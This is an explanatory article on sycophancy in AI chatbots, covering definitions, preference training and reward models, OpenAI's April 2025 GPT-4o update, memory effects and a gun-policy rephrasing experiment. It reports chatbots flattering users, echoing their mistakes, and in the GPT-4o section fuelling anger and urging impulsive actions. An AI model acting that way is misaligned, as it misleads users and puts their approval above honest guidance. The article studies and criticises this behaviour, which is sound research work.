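# Sycophancy, validation and politeness in chatbots, and whether they change what users think

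## What validation, politeness and attitude change mean

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Developers then train these models to give the kind of reply that human or automated judges prefer, a step called preference training. Sycophancy drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update after acknowledging that it had made the model sycophantic. By then people were asking chatbots about much more than facts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI.

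Researchers disagree about how this affirmation affects people. Some experiments suggest that courteous wording improves a conversation without changing opinions. Others suggest that validation makes people surer they are right, and still others that users take in the information a chatbot offers but discount the flattery. Researchers disagree partly because "validation" can mean acknowledging a feeling or endorsing an opinion, and because one measure can detect a change of mind that another misses.

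### One message, six replies

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) compared five dictionaries and found that they define sycophancy as insincere praise of the powerful by someone who hopes to gain from it. Research on chatbots mostly leaves out the motive, which nobody can observe, and examines the replies.

Suppose a user writes, "Gun laws should be much stricter. I lie awake worrying about my daughter's school, and people who oppose stricter laws just don't care whether children die." The message contains an opinion, a feeling and a sweeping claim about other people. A chatbot could answer in at least six ways.

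| Reply | Example | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | "You want much stricter gun laws, you worry about your daughter at school, and you believe opponents don't care about children." | No |
| Validating | "With a daughter at school, it makes sense that this keeps you awake." | Not by itself |
| Politely disagreeing | "I can see how much this matters to you. I'd question one part, though: many opponents have children too, and think a gun keeps them safer." | No |
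| Agreeing | "I agree. Gun laws should be much stricter." | One reply can't settle it |
| Flattering | "You're a remarkable parent, and you see this more clearly than most experts." | Yes |
| Agreeing with one-sided facts | "You're right, and the evidence backs you up," followed by three accurate findings in favour of stricter laws and none against. | Yes |

These verdicts mostly follow a test proposed in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026). A reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user has revealed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction or leaving out relevant alternatives. Politeness, warmth, fitting empathy and genuine agreement do not meet the test on their own.

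The restating reply attributes the claim about opponents to the user without endorsing or disputing it. The polite disagreement stays courteous while correcting the weakest part of the message. The validating reply accepts only the user's feeling, and a parent's worry needs no correction. Validation here means acknowledging that a person's feeling or view is legitimate or understandable, without necessarily agreeing with it. Clinicians use the word in much the same way. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines it as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". *The who and what of validation* explains that therapists deliberately combine validation with pressure to change in dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour.

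"Not by itself" is open to dispute, because the validating reply doesn't challenge the claim about opponents. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, would count that against the reply. They define sycophancy in advice as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. Their list of face-saving behaviours includes empathy without critique and silent acceptance of the user's framing. In one of their examples, a longboarder who had had several bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. The model supplied strategies, while a human adviser answered that the fear was healthy.

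It is hard to judge whether a chatbot's agreement is sycophantic, because the chatbot may have good grounds for agreeing. For factual questions, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, first establish what a model answers when the user has expressed no view. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the model then echoes a wrong claim it would otherwise have contradicted. Whether gun laws should be stricter has no agreed correct answer, but one could send the same chatbot two messages that differ only in whether the user wants stricter or looser laws. If it agrees with both users, its agreement depends on the user's view and gives neither of them any evidence about gun laws.

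Flattery needs no such check here, since nothing in the message is evidence of remarkable parenting or expertise. The one-sided reply is the hardest to spot, because every sentence in it may be true and the fault lies in which facts it includes. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 chatbot behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Behaviours that favoured the user's position indirectly, such as through selection or framing, averaged 1.20, about the same as open agreement and similar behaviours (1.13). The researchers were more lenient about indirect treatment of the user as a person, such as a deferential tone or softened criticism, which averaged 0.14.

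Researchers use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. Flattery is one form of it. A chatbot can be socially sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the literal statement but affirms the person. The example comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who also found that models affirm users' actions more often than people do.

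Experts do not apply the word "sycophancy" consistently. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, yet agreement between individual raters on the 24 behaviours was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tests of the models also measure different behaviours. One benchmark, SycEval, measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a factual answer, and it ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested. The benchmark from *Social Sycophancy*, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Both rankings could be right, so a claim that a chatbot is "less sycophantic" means little without knowing which behaviours the test covered.

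### Two kinds of "politeness prompt"

The phrase "politeness prompt" refers to two different interventions. One is a rephrasing suggestion, which offers a person a more courteous wording of a message before it goes to another person. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, a language model offered one member restating, validating and polite rewordings of their messages. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which a person about to send "You are incredibly naive" sees an alternative that begins "I think maybe you haven't considered this". The writer can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

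With a tone instruction, a developer or researcher tells a chatbot to be polite, warm, validating or blunt, and the user then talks to that chatbot directly. A default chatbot has no added instruction to agree or disagree, though preference training has already shaped it.

A chatbot's tone can be set separately from whether it agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that gave every chatbot the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The researchers varied only how the chatbot treated the user's views: one version supported them, another stayed impartial, and a third questioned them. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether a reply's style was warm or machine-like separately from whether it took the user's side.

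Other experiments combine the two, and the word "validate" often makes this hard to notice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that supported people's political beliefs with chatbots that challenged them. The supportive one had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, which goes well past acknowledging a feeling. For Argyle and colleagues, validation means affirming that others may legitimately hold different opinions, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue". It would not be surprising if this courtesy towards an opponent had different effects from a chatbot agreeing with its user.

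### What researchers measure

Perceived quality is how good, respectful, useful or satisfying people say a reply or conversation was. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether they "felt heard and understood by my partner". Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations, rate how much they trusted the chatbot and how useful and enjoyable talking to it would be, and say whether they would use it. Perceived quality is separate from attitude change, since a person can rate a conversation highly without changing any opinions, or rate it poorly even though it changed their mind.

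Some measures concern political opponents. Democratic reciprocity is the willingness to grant opponents the same hearing and respect one wants for oneself. Argyle and colleagues measured it with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation", which covers opponents in general, not only the partner in the chat. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked American partisans to rate each party from 0 to 100 and took the difference. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 scores 50. That score falls to 45 if they either warm to the other party by five points or cool towards their own by five.

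An issue attitude is a person's position on a question, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, looser or unchanged. Certainty is how sure the person is of that position. Two people can both want stricter laws while only one is open to reconsidering, so a conversation can make someone more certain of a position without changing it.

Finally, studies can measure what people do. Cheng and colleagues asked participants who had discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot how willing they were to apologise or to change their own behaviour. This measures intentions, which people do not always act on. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded actual choices in 30 decision tasks, such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. Before any chat, each participant said which way they were leaning. Choices converge if people who lean in opposite directions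 end up closer together than they would have without the conversation, and diverge if they end up further apart.

### Why an unchanged average can hide movement

Attitude extremity is how far a person's attitude on an issue is from the midpoint of the scale, in either direction. For example, on a 7-point scale where 1 means much looser gun laws and 7 means much stricter ones, the midpoint is 4. Ann starts at 3 and Ben at 5, so their average attitude is 4 and their average extremity is 1. After separate conversations with a chatbot that agrees with each of them, Ann moves to 2 and Ben to 6. Their average attitude is still 4, but their average extremity has doubled to 2.

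| | Ann | Ben | Average attitude | Average extremity | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Both move outward | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both move inward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both move towards stricter laws | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who measured only the average attitude would report no change in the second and third rows, where the two people moved in opposite directions. In the last row, the chatbot persuaded both people in the same direction, but their average extremity did not change. An experiment that finds "no effect on attitudes" therefore rules out only the kind of change its measure could detect.

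Extremity can be measured in more than one way. Kim and colleagues use a 0–100 scale with a midpoint of 50 and score movement relative to the side a person started on. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 is still 10 points from the midpoint, so a simple distance measure registers no change, while Kim and colleagues' measure counts 20 points of moderation. The choice of measure matters only for people who change sides by crossing the midpoint.

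Extremity is worth tracking because more extreme attitudes tend to be more stable, harder to change and better predictors of behaviour, according to research summarised in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*.

### What a comparison can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the difference in treatment. That difference is always measured against the comparison group. If certainty averages 70 out of 100 after a sycophantic chat and 60 after a challenging one, the sycophantic chatbot may have raised it or the challenging one may have lowered it. To tell which happened, researchers need a group that had neither conversation.

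The main experiments use different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a group that made its decisions without any chat. Rathje and colleagues had their control group talk to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic AI chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), so that group still chatted with a bot but not about politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, which isolates the effect of taking the user's side but doesn't show how either compares with no advice. Kim and colleagues compared their other chatbots with one that posed as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them, so when they report that a conversation reduced polarization, they mean that polarization was lower than after a chat with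 the agreeing chatbot.

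## Why chatbots tend to validate their users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and developers train chatbots on what people prefer. Experiments support part of this explanation, but studies from 2026 found that models already agree with users a great deal before preference training starts, and that stored information about a user can make a finished chatbot agree more.

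### How preference training works

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers that people or other models have written. Preference training usually follows, in four steps:

1. A model produces two replies to the same message.
2. A judge picks the better one. The judge may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or another language model.
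3. Developers fit a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, so that its scores predict the judges' choices.
4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Fitting the reward model usually relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A has the score rA and reply B the score rB, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is:

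1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Each reply's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give each a 50% chance. Suppose replies A and B are equally accurate and clear, but only A agrees with the user, which adds 0.4 to its score. A's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. In practice, developers start from the choices and fit the scores to them, so if agreeing replies win about 60% of such comparisons, the fitted reward model adds about 0.4 for agreement.

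Raters can reward sycophancy even if they don't enjoy flattery. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a rater may share the user's mistaken belief and pick the reply that repeats it. They suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

The final step can turn a 60% lean into a habit. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With a 0.4 advantage for agreement and everything else equal, the formula gives these rates of agreement:

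| Training pressure (β) | Model that agreed 50% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 36% |

Training on the choices of judges who favoured agreement six times in ten can therefore produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time. Light training changes a model much less if it rarely agreed at first. Real reward models also score accuracy, which can outweigh agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs only when agreeing replies score higher than corrections on an average that gives extra weight to the highest scores.

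### What the early studies found

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had models read a user's short biography and stated views, then choose between two answers to a question on which the user's opinion was clear. Large models mostly chose the answer that matched the user's opinion. According to the summary in Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, this was true even of models without preference training, and preference training neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

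That experiment measured the models' answers but did not test what human judges reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the judges' choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had used for preference training. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the human choice.

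Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Judges also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, all else equal. In the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the chance from 50% to 56% takes a score advantage of 0.24, so the 0.4 in the worked example is larger than any single feature's effect in this dataset.

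Sharma and colleagues then wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that convincingly agreed. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 agreeing replies. The results suggest that judges sometimes reward agreement because they can't tell that it is wrong.

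Optimising replies against that reward model had mixed effects. As its training progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' arguments and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training, so preference training could not have been its only source.

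### Does preference training amplify agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

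Human choices also lean less towards agreement than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. In many cases, people were choosing replies that agreed with users who were right.

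Personal and moral questions are an exception. When the user's claim was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference seems to depend heavily on who judges and what they are asked to judge.

An AI judge can make a chatbot more likely to validate its users even if no human prefers validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for agreement. The researchers trained a small model on instructions that emphasised each of 20 values, and again on instructions that favoured the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised, 36.9% with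 them suppressed and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The results therefore show that an AI judge can have this effect, but give little indication of how common it is.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three small models after each stage of training, using intermediate versions that the developers had published. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training.

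Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3, one of the same models. On their measure, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, whereas Yang and colleagues found increases of only 2 to 4 points at that stage. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on pairs of replies in which one model wrote the preferred reply and another wrote the rejected one. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the new model became. Preference training can apparently pass on sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred replies, even if no judge selected replies for agreeing with the user.

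Part of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between adopting an answer the user suggests and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested both behaviours in 13 versions of small open models, using multiple-choice questions. Models with only pretraining already shifted towards an answer that the user suggested in the question. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, most of these models largely kept it, while every version with further training gave way more often. In one model family, giving way peaked after supervised fine-tuning and fell with preference training, while in another it increased at each stage.

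The pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' study gave in much more readily, but the simulated users in that study kept objecting and added arguments and citations. Together, the studies suggest that preference training sometimes amplifies agreement but isn't its only cause. They mostly cover models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so preference training may contribute more or less in the much larger systems that most people use.

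### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of preference training going wrong involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy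 in check".

That explanation fits the worked formula, in which a reward for accuracy can cancel a small reward for agreement until something reduces the accuracy reward's weight. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, a test that would have shown how much that signal contributed.

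OpenAI's testing missed the problem. Standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

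OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good.

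### Imitation of supportive writing

Perez and colleagues suggested that models might learn to agree from their pretraining text, because people in online discussions often talk to others who share their views. A model that continues such a conversation realistically will express agreement. But in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found that they sided with the user only slightly more than half the time (53.7% for davinci, where 50% would mean no lean).

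Yao and colleagues offer better evidence that models learn during pretraining to favour answers from more credible sources. Their pretrained models moved further towards an answer attributed to a professor than towards one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Later versions mostly kept this ordering. However, mentioning an answer without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of the apparent deference is just a response to the answer being mentioned.

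Supervised fine-tuning seems to matter more for emotional validation. On the benchmark from *Social Sycophancy*, which scores personal advice, Yang and colleagues' models scored 41–53% after pretraining and 74–84% after fine-tuning. Validation of the user's feelings rose sharply during fine-tuning, whereas the pretrained models already commonly accepted the user's framing.

To trace this to the training data, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make the models more or less sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each dataset produced the pattern. In every model the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning, and the highest scorers tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad".

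This evidence is suggestive, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can't establish a cause. A firmer test would be to train the same model with and without the supportive material. Other chatbots that had been through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the apparent imitation of human warmth may be imitation of those chatbots' sycophancy.

### What users reveal about themselves

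Researchers can test directly how a user's opinion affects a chatbot's response by changing one sentence and keeping everything else the same. Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The feedback became more positive when the user added "I really like the argument" and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. On factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure".

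Chatbots also tend to agree more with users who seem less willing to hear disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages from users who varied in how open they seemed to it. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% with the least open users and 14.0% with the most open. Chatbots may therefore be less likely to correct the users who most need it.

These experiments show what triggers agreement, but not why the model responds that way. A preference for agreement can affect a reply only if the chatbot can tell what the user thinks, and the chatbot could have learned to agree through either preference training or imitation.

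### Memory and long conversations

Many chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so a user may reveal a leaning without stating it in the current question. Using invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

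Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was at fault.

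Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile based on a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information in the profiles.

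The effect of a long conversation on agreement varies. The students' full histories raised agreement by only 2 to 12 points in the three models that responded strongly to profiles, but by 25 points in Llama 4 Scout. Unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a long series of science and mathematics questions slightly reduced agreement, whereas a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation was another user's. Personal content seems to matter more than length, although models differ.

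These tests of adding memory were controlled, so they support a causal claim better than the evidence on imitation does. They don't show how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Commercial interest in return visits

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising gains when people keep coming back. If they return more often to a chatbot that affirms them, the company has a reason to reward agreement, or at least not to look very hard for it. Yang and colleagues assert that developers tend to benefit from this extra engagement while users bear most of the risk, but they offer this claim as background and don't test it.

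Parts of the argument have support. OpenAI tracks usage patterns as well as ratings when it tests new versions, and it decided to launch GPT-4o because test users responded favourably. Users can also rate a chatbot lower for being independent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people rated a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. A developer who trusts such ratings could make a chatbot sycophantic without intending to.

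The claim that developers accept sycophancy because it is profitable remains an inference. OpenAI released a version that its test users had liked, but withdrew it within days and said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reflect concern for users, or a judgement that obvious flattery is bad for business. Models from non-commercial developers can also be sycophantic. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored 87% and 74% on Yang and colleagues' test of personal advice, although commercial models may have written some of their training data. Internal records showing that a company kept a sycophantic model because it increased usage would be much stronger evidence of a profit motive.

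## The view that polite rephrasing improves talk and leaves opinions alone

Besides affirming its own user, a language model can help that user write more politely to someone else. Researchers who favour this second use think that people can feel heard by an opponent without changing their minds, and that an assistant respects people by leaving their opinions alone. Two large experiments found that this help improved conversations without detectably changing opinions, though they could have missed some kinds of change.

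### The case for leaving opinions alone

Argyle, Bail and colleagues make the fullest argument for this view in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, which reports their 2023 study of gun-policy conversations. They start from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory which holds that citizens owe one another reasons and a fair hearing. On this account, a conversation can succeed even if nobody concedes anything, as long as each person feels the other listened.

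Trained moderators can teach people to restate an opponent's point or acknowledge it as legitimate, but they reach only a tiny share of the people who argue about politics online. Even people who learn these techniques may forget them or not feel like using them during a quarrel. A language model can suggest the wording just before someone sends a message.

The argument from respect is partly that an assistant designed to change opinions would have to favour some over others, and whoever ran it could push a political agenda on many people. Argyle and colleagues therefore told their assistant to preserve each writer's position, and they let writers refuse its suggestions. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would feel better understood and show more democratic reciprocity, with no effect on their policy attitudes.

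Anne Rasmussen, a political scientist who co-wrote the second experiment, also thinks better debate is worth having even when nobody changes their mind. In King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025), she called respectful discussion without persuasion "a valuable democratic outcome in itself". She likewise described a more open and respectful debate culture as a democratic gain in the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025).

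### How the gun-policy experiment worked

In October 2022, 1,574 Americans joined online chats about gun regulation. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, so every pair disagreed, though not always sharply. In about two thirds of the pairs, one person received help from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The other pairs chatted without it, as a control group.

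The assistant worked as follows:

1. The writer composed a message of more than four words.
2. The platform held the message back and gave GPT-3 the recent conversation, along with worked examples of good rewordings.
3. The writer saw a restating, a validating and a politer version in random order, and sent one of them, edited one or kept the original.
4. The platform repeated this on every other turn, however polite the writer's own message was.

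The assistant made suggestions 2,742 times, and writers accepted one on 1,798 of those occasions, about two thirds. Some press reports wrongly give 2,742 as the number accepted. According to the supplement to an earlier version of the study, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), people edited only nine suggestions and otherwise used them unchanged or not at all.

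### Who benefited

After the chat, participants rated the conversation and answered questions about people who disagreed with them on guns. Argyle and colleagues found that the partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in control chats of similar length, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In chats long enough for four suggestions, which the researchers counted as full treatment, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

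The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations reliably higher. That makes sense, because the assistant had improved the messages they sent, not the ones they received. But their democratic reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'. Writing courteously may have changed how they saw their opponents, or their partners may have answered more kindly. There is some evidence for the second explanation. After the first accepted suggestion, the messages people wrote without help were less toxic than those at the same stage of control chats.

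Only 698 participants, or 44%, were in chats that reached full length, so the researchers compared assisted chats with control chats that lasted equally long. The comparison is fair as long as the assistant didn't affect who stayed, and they found no sign that it did. But the 6-point gain applies to people willing to keep talking to an opponent about guns, who may be unusually patient.

The earlier version also reports results for everyone, including people whose chats ended before the first suggestion. It used slightly different questions, with a seven-item quality score and a "divisiveness" score that combined affective polarization with lack of respect and understanding for opponents. The averages, converted here to a 0–100 scale, were:

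| Measure | Control | Partner of assisted writer | Assisted writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality, everyone | 71 | 73 | 71 |
| Conversation quality, full-length chats | 77 | 80 | 78 |
| Divisiveness, everyone | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| Divisiveness, full-length chats | 32 | 25 | 28 |
| Size of change in gun attitudes, everyone | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Size of change in gun attitudes, full-length chats | 9 | 8 | 7 |

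Across all participants, including those who left early, the partners' 2-point gain in quality was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and their 2-point drop in divisiveness was not significant (p = 0.12). These figures are probably the better guide to the effect of such an assistant on a real platform, where many users would also leave early.

Nearly three months later, 80% of participants answered a follow-up survey, and the drop in divisiveness had disappeared. Argyle and colleagues did not find this surprising after one short chat. They had seen no initial effect on gun attitudes, so they didn't analyse later changes in them, and a delayed change of opinion remains possible. Later experiments on feelings towards opponents, such as those by Kim and colleagues and in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), suggest that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the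 conversation.

### How firm is the finding of no attitude change?

The researchers asked about specific policies, such as banning assault-style weapons or letting teachers carry guns, before and after the chat and combined the answers into one score. That score changed by an average of 9 points in control chats and 8 points for both partners and assisted writers, so there is no sign that the assistant made people's opinions change more.

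A result like this only counts against effects that the study was large enough to notice. Researchers often ask what effect a study would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. For two groups of n people each, the answer is roughly:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/n)

In the whole sample, with about 525 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). In full-length chats, with about 233 people per group, the threshold was 0.26. The standard deviation of attitude change was about 12 points, so these thresholds equal about 2 and 3 points.

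The supplement shows the confidence intervals only in a chart, but they can be estimated from its averages and standard deviations. For partners compared with the control group, the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +0.4 points. In full-length chats, it runs from about −3.2 to +1.2. Both intervals could be off by a point because the published averages are rounded. The assistant is therefore unlikely to have increased how far opinions moved by more than a point or two.

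The difference between the results for conversation quality and attitudes is less clear than it looks. Quality rose by only about 0.12 standard deviations across the whole sample, and an effect of that size on attitudes would have been statistically significant only about half the time.

A more serious problem is that Argyle and colleagues measured the size of each person's change but ignored its direction. If two opponents started at 40 and 60 and each moved 9 points, they would record the same change whether the gap between the opponents grew to 38 points or shrank to 2.

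Supporters and opponents were evenly matched, so the researchers expected no overall drift towards stricter or looser laws and ignored the direction of opinion change. But they could have scored whether each person moved towards or away from their partner's view.

Averaging the size of changes also makes the test less sensitive, because people rarely answer a survey in exactly the same way twice. If answers drifted at random by an average of 9 points, following a bell curve, then moving every person 2 points towards their partner would raise the average size of change only to about 9.1. A rise to 11, the smallest the study could reliably detect, would require everyone to move 7 or 8 points. Real changes were more uneven than a bell curve, so these figures are rough. Still, the assistant could have brought opponents a few points closer together, or pushed them a few points apart, without the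 study detecting it.

This gap would be easy to fill, since the researchers have published their anonymised data and anyone could score the direction of change. No direct replication seems to have appeared yet.

The experiment also can't show how much of the 9-point change came from talking and how much from inconsistent survey answers, because everyone in it had a conversation. Everyone discussed guns, a subject on which many Americans have firm opinions, and the assistant wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Some of the same researchers have since used language models to study persuasion directly, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). Political opinions can change, and *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that AI programs can persuade people to moderate theirs.

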